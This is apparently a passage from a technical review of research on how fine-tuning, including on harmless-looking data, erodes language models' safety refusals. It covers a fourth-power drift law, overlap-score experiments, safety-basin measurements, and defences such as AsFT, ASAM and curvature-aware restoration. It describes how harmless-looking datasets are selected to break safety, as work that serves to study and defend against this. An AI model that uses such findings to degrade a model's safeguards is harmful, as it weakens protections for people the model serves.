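For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The same small change in $w$ therefore affects the model about 25 times as much when $p$ is 0.5 as when it is 0.99. With many weights, the Fisher information is a matrix. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue of each gives the model's sensitivity to changes in that direction.

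### Three conditions and a fourth-power law

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, $H$ the matrix of second derivatives that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move, and $P$ the projection that keeps only the part of a change along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues state three conditions under which alignment is unstable:

- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of the Fisher matrix's sensitivity.
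- Initial orthogonality: the first fine-tuning step almost misses those directions, so $Pg$ is close to zero.
- Curvature coupling: following the gradient turns it towards those directions, so $\lVert F^{1/2} P H g \rVert$ is at least some positive number $\kappa$.

Fine-tuning for a short time $t$ (roughly the number of steps times the learning rate) changes the weights by about

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,H g$$

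The first term has no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does, so the model drifts into them in proportion to $t^2$. The safety loss depends on the square of this drift, so it is at least about $\kappa^2 t^4/8$. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the first step already points into the sensitive directions, as one would expect with harmful data, the loss grows with $t^2$ even without coupling.

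A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, is enough to derive the law. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x + \gamma xy$ and the safety loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, so that $y$ is the sensitive weight and $x$ has no effect on safety. Training moves each weight against its gradient:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 - \gamma y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -\gamma x$$

At the origin, only $x$ moves. It grows to about $t$, so $y$ begins to fall at a rate of about $\gamma t$ and reaches $-\gamma t^2/2$. The safety loss is then

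$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

With $\lambda = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the loss is about 0.00001 at $t = 0.1$, 0.125 at $t = 1$, and 2 at $t = 2$. Someone who checked the model early in training would find almost nothing wrong, even though the damage grows smoothly throughout.

Because of the coupling term $\gamma xy$, lowering $y$ does not help with the task at first, but it does once $x$ has grown. Something similar might happen in a chat model if refusing less helps it match the training answers only after it has learned their style.

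The formula also suggests that weakening the coupling delays the loss only modestly. Cutting $\gamma$ to a tenth makes the loss 100 times smaller at any given point in training, but the model reaches the same loss after only about 3.2 times as much training.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof assumes that the aligned model already gives ideal answers to safety prompts, so no small change could improve them. An appendix relaxes this assumption but still requires the safety loss to rise at least quadratically around the starting weights. Real aligned models are unlikely to be exactly at such a minimum. If the safety loss has a nonzero slope at the starting weights, fine-tuning could raise or lower it in direct proportion to $t$, and that linear change would hide a fourth-power effect early on.

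The theory also describes smooth training over a short, unspecified time, whereas actual fine-tuning often takes a few dozen fairly large steps with an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient. The result is a lower bound that applies only where coupling exists, and it does not show that every harmless dataset has this coupling with refusals.

There is a mathematical gap too. The proof bounds the terms it leaves out only by a multiple of $t^3$, and for small $t$ that can be larger than $t^4$. This matters because the set of safe weights can itself be curved. Suppose the safety loss in the two-weight model were

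$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(y + \frac{\gamma x^2}{2}\right)^2$$

At the origin, this loss has the same Fisher matrix as before, and all three conditions hold with the same numbers. But the safe valley now bends the same way as the training path, so at $t = 2$ the safety loss is about 0.0002 instead of 2. Springer and colleagues extend their result to sensitive directions that rotate during training, if the coupling is stronger than the rotation. They did not measure either quantity in a real model.

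Freezing $y$ has opposite effects in the two examples. In the first, it prevents all the damage, as would removing the $y$ part of every update. This kind of drift happens only when the sensitive weights are free to move, so it cannot explain why fine-tuning still damages safety when those weights are frozen exactly. In the curved example, freezing $y$ causes the damage because the other weight still moves and $y$ can no longer compensate. The safety loss is 0.125 at $t = 1$ and 2 at $t = 2$. Freezing can therefore fail if the safe value of a frozen weight depends on weights that are still changing. This is one way to understand alternative pathways, but it is a different mechanism from the drift in the fourth-power law.

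### How well overlap predicted the damage

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They first estimated a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from 100 safe answers in BeaverTails, after using a random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. In every kind of matrix, a few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. Some of this concentration was inevitable, because 100 examples on any topic can produce at most 100 directions with non-zero sensitivity.

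They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each weight matrix:

$$\text{overlap} = (R\,\Delta w)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta w)$$

$\Delta w$ is the change in the matrix, written as one long list, and $R$ is the same random projection. The score is high when the update is large along sensitive directions. Gemini-2.5-Flash rated the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

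| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2, LoRA | Llama-3.2, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Qwen3, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 1.10 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.31 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 2.92 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 1.10 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 3.42 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to break safety | 1.18 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.78 |
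| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 3.86 |
| 100 harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.89 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 3.98 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but with LoRA, Llama-3.2 was no more harmful after training on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated the bad-advice and harmful datasets from the three harmless ones. It did much less well at identifying harmless-looking data that make a model more harmful, the problem that motivated the theory. The selected Alpaca examples look harmless but raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, and their overlap was not clearly higher than that of the harmless datasets. The mathematics problems also had low overlap, yet they raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the effect of bad medical advice.

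The size of the updates may explain some of the overlap score's success. Doubling an update quadruples its score without changing its direction, and larger updates probably do more damage whatever their direction. Dividing the score by the squared length of the update would separate the effect of direction from the effect of size.

With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, or that its updates depend more on curvature coupling, which the score does not include. The coupling took too much computation for them to measure. So the experiments support low-rank sensitivity and, with full fine-tuning, some link between overlap and harm, but they don't test the coupling or the fourth-power law.

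A fairly simple way to test the law directly would be to save the model after every step of harmless fine-tuning, measure the safety loss each time, and plot loss against time on logarithmic axes. The theory predicts a slope of 4 early in training, compared with 2 when the first step already points into the sensitive directions.

It would also help to compare overlap with predictors that don't involve curvature, such as the similarity between fine-tuning data and alignment data, which Hsiung, Pang and colleagues study in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

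### Whether alignment is sharp or flat

The larger study *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) supported one of the three conditions but complicated the picture of alignment as a sharp region. It compared the Fisher matrix for refusals with one for science questions, a control that Springer and colleagues lacked. Sensitivity was concentrated in both cases, with the most sensitive direction accounting for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. Refusals resemble each other more than answers to science questions do, which could explain the difference.

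Guo and colleagues also found that extra safety training made the model's refusals about a hundred times less sensitive to weight changes in most layers. Training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples then raised the sensitivity of one MLP matrix in the last layer 11.2-fold, while training on science questions raised it 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning breaks safety by making the part of the network that turns recognition of harm into a refusal more sensitive to weight changes.

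The sharpening could be a result of the model refusing less, rather than a cause, because sensitivity was measured using refusals as the target answers. In the one-weight model, the squared gradient for a refusal is $(1-p)^2$, so raising the probability of refusing from 90% to 99% makes it a hundred times smaller, and lowering the probability back to 90% makes it a hundred times larger. A model that has stopped refusing would therefore look sharper by this measure, whatever made it stop. This doesn't explain why the middle layers continued to flatten, so there may also be a real local effect.

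The activation experiment has a similar problem. Copying the aligned model's final-layer activations into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its original preference for refusing. But the model does almost no computation between the final layer and the choice of the next word, so this copy would restore the preference even if all the damage had occurred in much earlier layers.

The most useful evidence on initial orthogonality comes from experiments that vary how training examples are selected. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Attack success was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples and 6.2% before fine-tuning, so avoiding the obviously dangerous directions reduced the damage but left most of it. A second method of selecting low-conflict examples gave 66.7%, and this method did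 worse than random selection in a version of the model with extra safety training. These results are consistent with harmless-looking updates turning toward harmful directions during training, but other indirect effects could also produce them.

### The narrow safety basin

Measuring the basin along random directions does not distinguish one direction from another. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far they could move the weights along two specific directions before safety failed. One was the alignment direction, which runs from a base model to its aligned version, and the other was the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

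| Model | Tolerated distance, alignment direction | Tolerated distance, harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.005 |

The basin was 13 to 67 times as wide along the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues describe it as a narrow corridor, and infer that updates are dangerous when they leave the alignment direction. Their method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

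$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\lVert (I - C)\,\Delta W \rVert^2$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $C$ is the exact projection onto the alignment directions. Hsu and colleagues also tried this projection for Safe LoRA.

That inference doesn't follow from the measured distances. A direction chosen because it makes the model harmful will naturally have a short safe distance, and most directions at right angles to the alignment direction have nothing to do with harm. Peng and colleagues tested random directions, almost all of which are of this kind, and found that small steps along them did no damage.

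Yang and colleagues also argue that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to alignment, with an average cosine of 0.0006 compared with 0.0085 for random directions. But two random directions in just one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix typically have a cosine of about 0.0002, so their random baseline is puzzlingly high. The harmful updates are not unusually close to perpendicular when compared with 0.0002 instead.

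The empirical results are better than the argument for them. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a varying share of them harmful and the rest for news classification. Harm is the percentage of new malicious instructions that the model answers unsafely.

| Share of harmful examples | Harm, ordinary fine-tuning | Harm, Safe LoRA | Harm, AsFT | Accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy, AsFT |
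|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 83.8% | 82.8% |

Across four models trained with 10% harmful data, AsFT lowered average harm from 43.1% to 7.6% with little effect on accuracy. When the data was entirely harmless, there was almost no damage to prevent, so the experiments provide little evidence about drift caused by harmless data.

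It isn't clear what the penalty restrains. As with Safe LoRA, if the alignment difference is full-rank, the projection would leave every update unchanged and there would be nothing to penalise. Otherwise, the penalty may work mainly by keeping the whole update small. Yang and colleagues found that penalising the part of the update along the alignment direction did not reduce harm, but if that part is small, penalising it would hardly constrain training. Penalising the size of the whole update would be a better control.

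### Tests of curvature-aware methods

Springer and colleagues call for methods that account for curvature and follow the sensitive directions as they change. The closest large test so far gave only partly encouraging results. Guo and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM), which steers training towards weights where small changes to them barely affect the fine-tuning loss, with full fine-tuning and LoRA on Alpaca. They measured attack success on HEx-PHI.

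| Model and method | 100 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% |

ASAM reduced the damage from fine-tuning on 100 examples, especially in Qwen, but hardly at all with 5,000. This fits the two-weight model, in which weaker coupling delays the damage without preventing it. However, ASAM flattens the fine-tuning loss in general, not specifically the coupling with refusals, so its failure is weak evidence against more targeted methods. LoRA, which doesn't use curvature, protected both models far better.

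The training was also unusually destructive. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test, from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above guessing, so the loss of refusals was only part of a much broader degradation.

Repairing a model afterwards has worked better. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, make harmful answers less likely while changing the weights least where the useful task is most sensitive. If $H_{\text{retain}}$ describes the curvature of the loss on useful data, the correction is

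$$\Delta\theta = H_{\text{retain}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harmful}}$$

Suppose raising the harmful loss calls for equal changes to two weights, but the useful loss is 100 times as curved along the first. The correction then changes the second weight 100 times as much as the first. After LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, the correction lowered the rate of harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also widened the safety basin, raising Qwen's average safety score under random weight changes from 21.1 to 56.1.

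Unlike Safe LoRA, the method uses harmful examples, so the comparison with Safe LoRA's 11.0% in Llama is uneven. The theory concerns how training bends towards safety-sensitive directions as it proceeds, but the method relies on the curvature of the useful task at the end of training, so the method's success doesn't show that such bending caused the damage.

Some defences that act during training can backfire on harmless data. One of these, Vaccine, perturbs a model's internal representations. According to *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, attacks succeeded 99% of the time in one experiment with Vaccine, because without harmful examples the perturbations pushed the model towards harmful behaviour. Bach and colleagues found that Vaccine had a small benefit after training on Dolly, so the effect evidently depends on the setting.

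*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects every weight update so that it satisfies $\Delta W X = 0$, where $X$ holds a layer's inputs on harmful prompts. Springer and colleagues warn that fixed projections go out of date as the sensitive directions rotate, but this one could stay valid, at least for the prompts used to build it. If every update in every layer satisfied the condition exactly, the first layer's outputs on those prompts would not change, so neither would the second layer's inputs, and so on through the network. In practice, the condition holds only approximately because the method ignores input directions below a small threshold, and the model's behavior on other harmful prompts could still drift.

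*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proposes a method that limits the share of safety examples whose loss worsens by more than a set amount, and changes the fine-tuning direction only as much as needed to stay within that limit. Because the limit applies to the examples' losses rather than to weights or directions chosen beforehand, the method can still detect damage when the sensitive directions change, but only for the kinds of harm that the safety examples cover.
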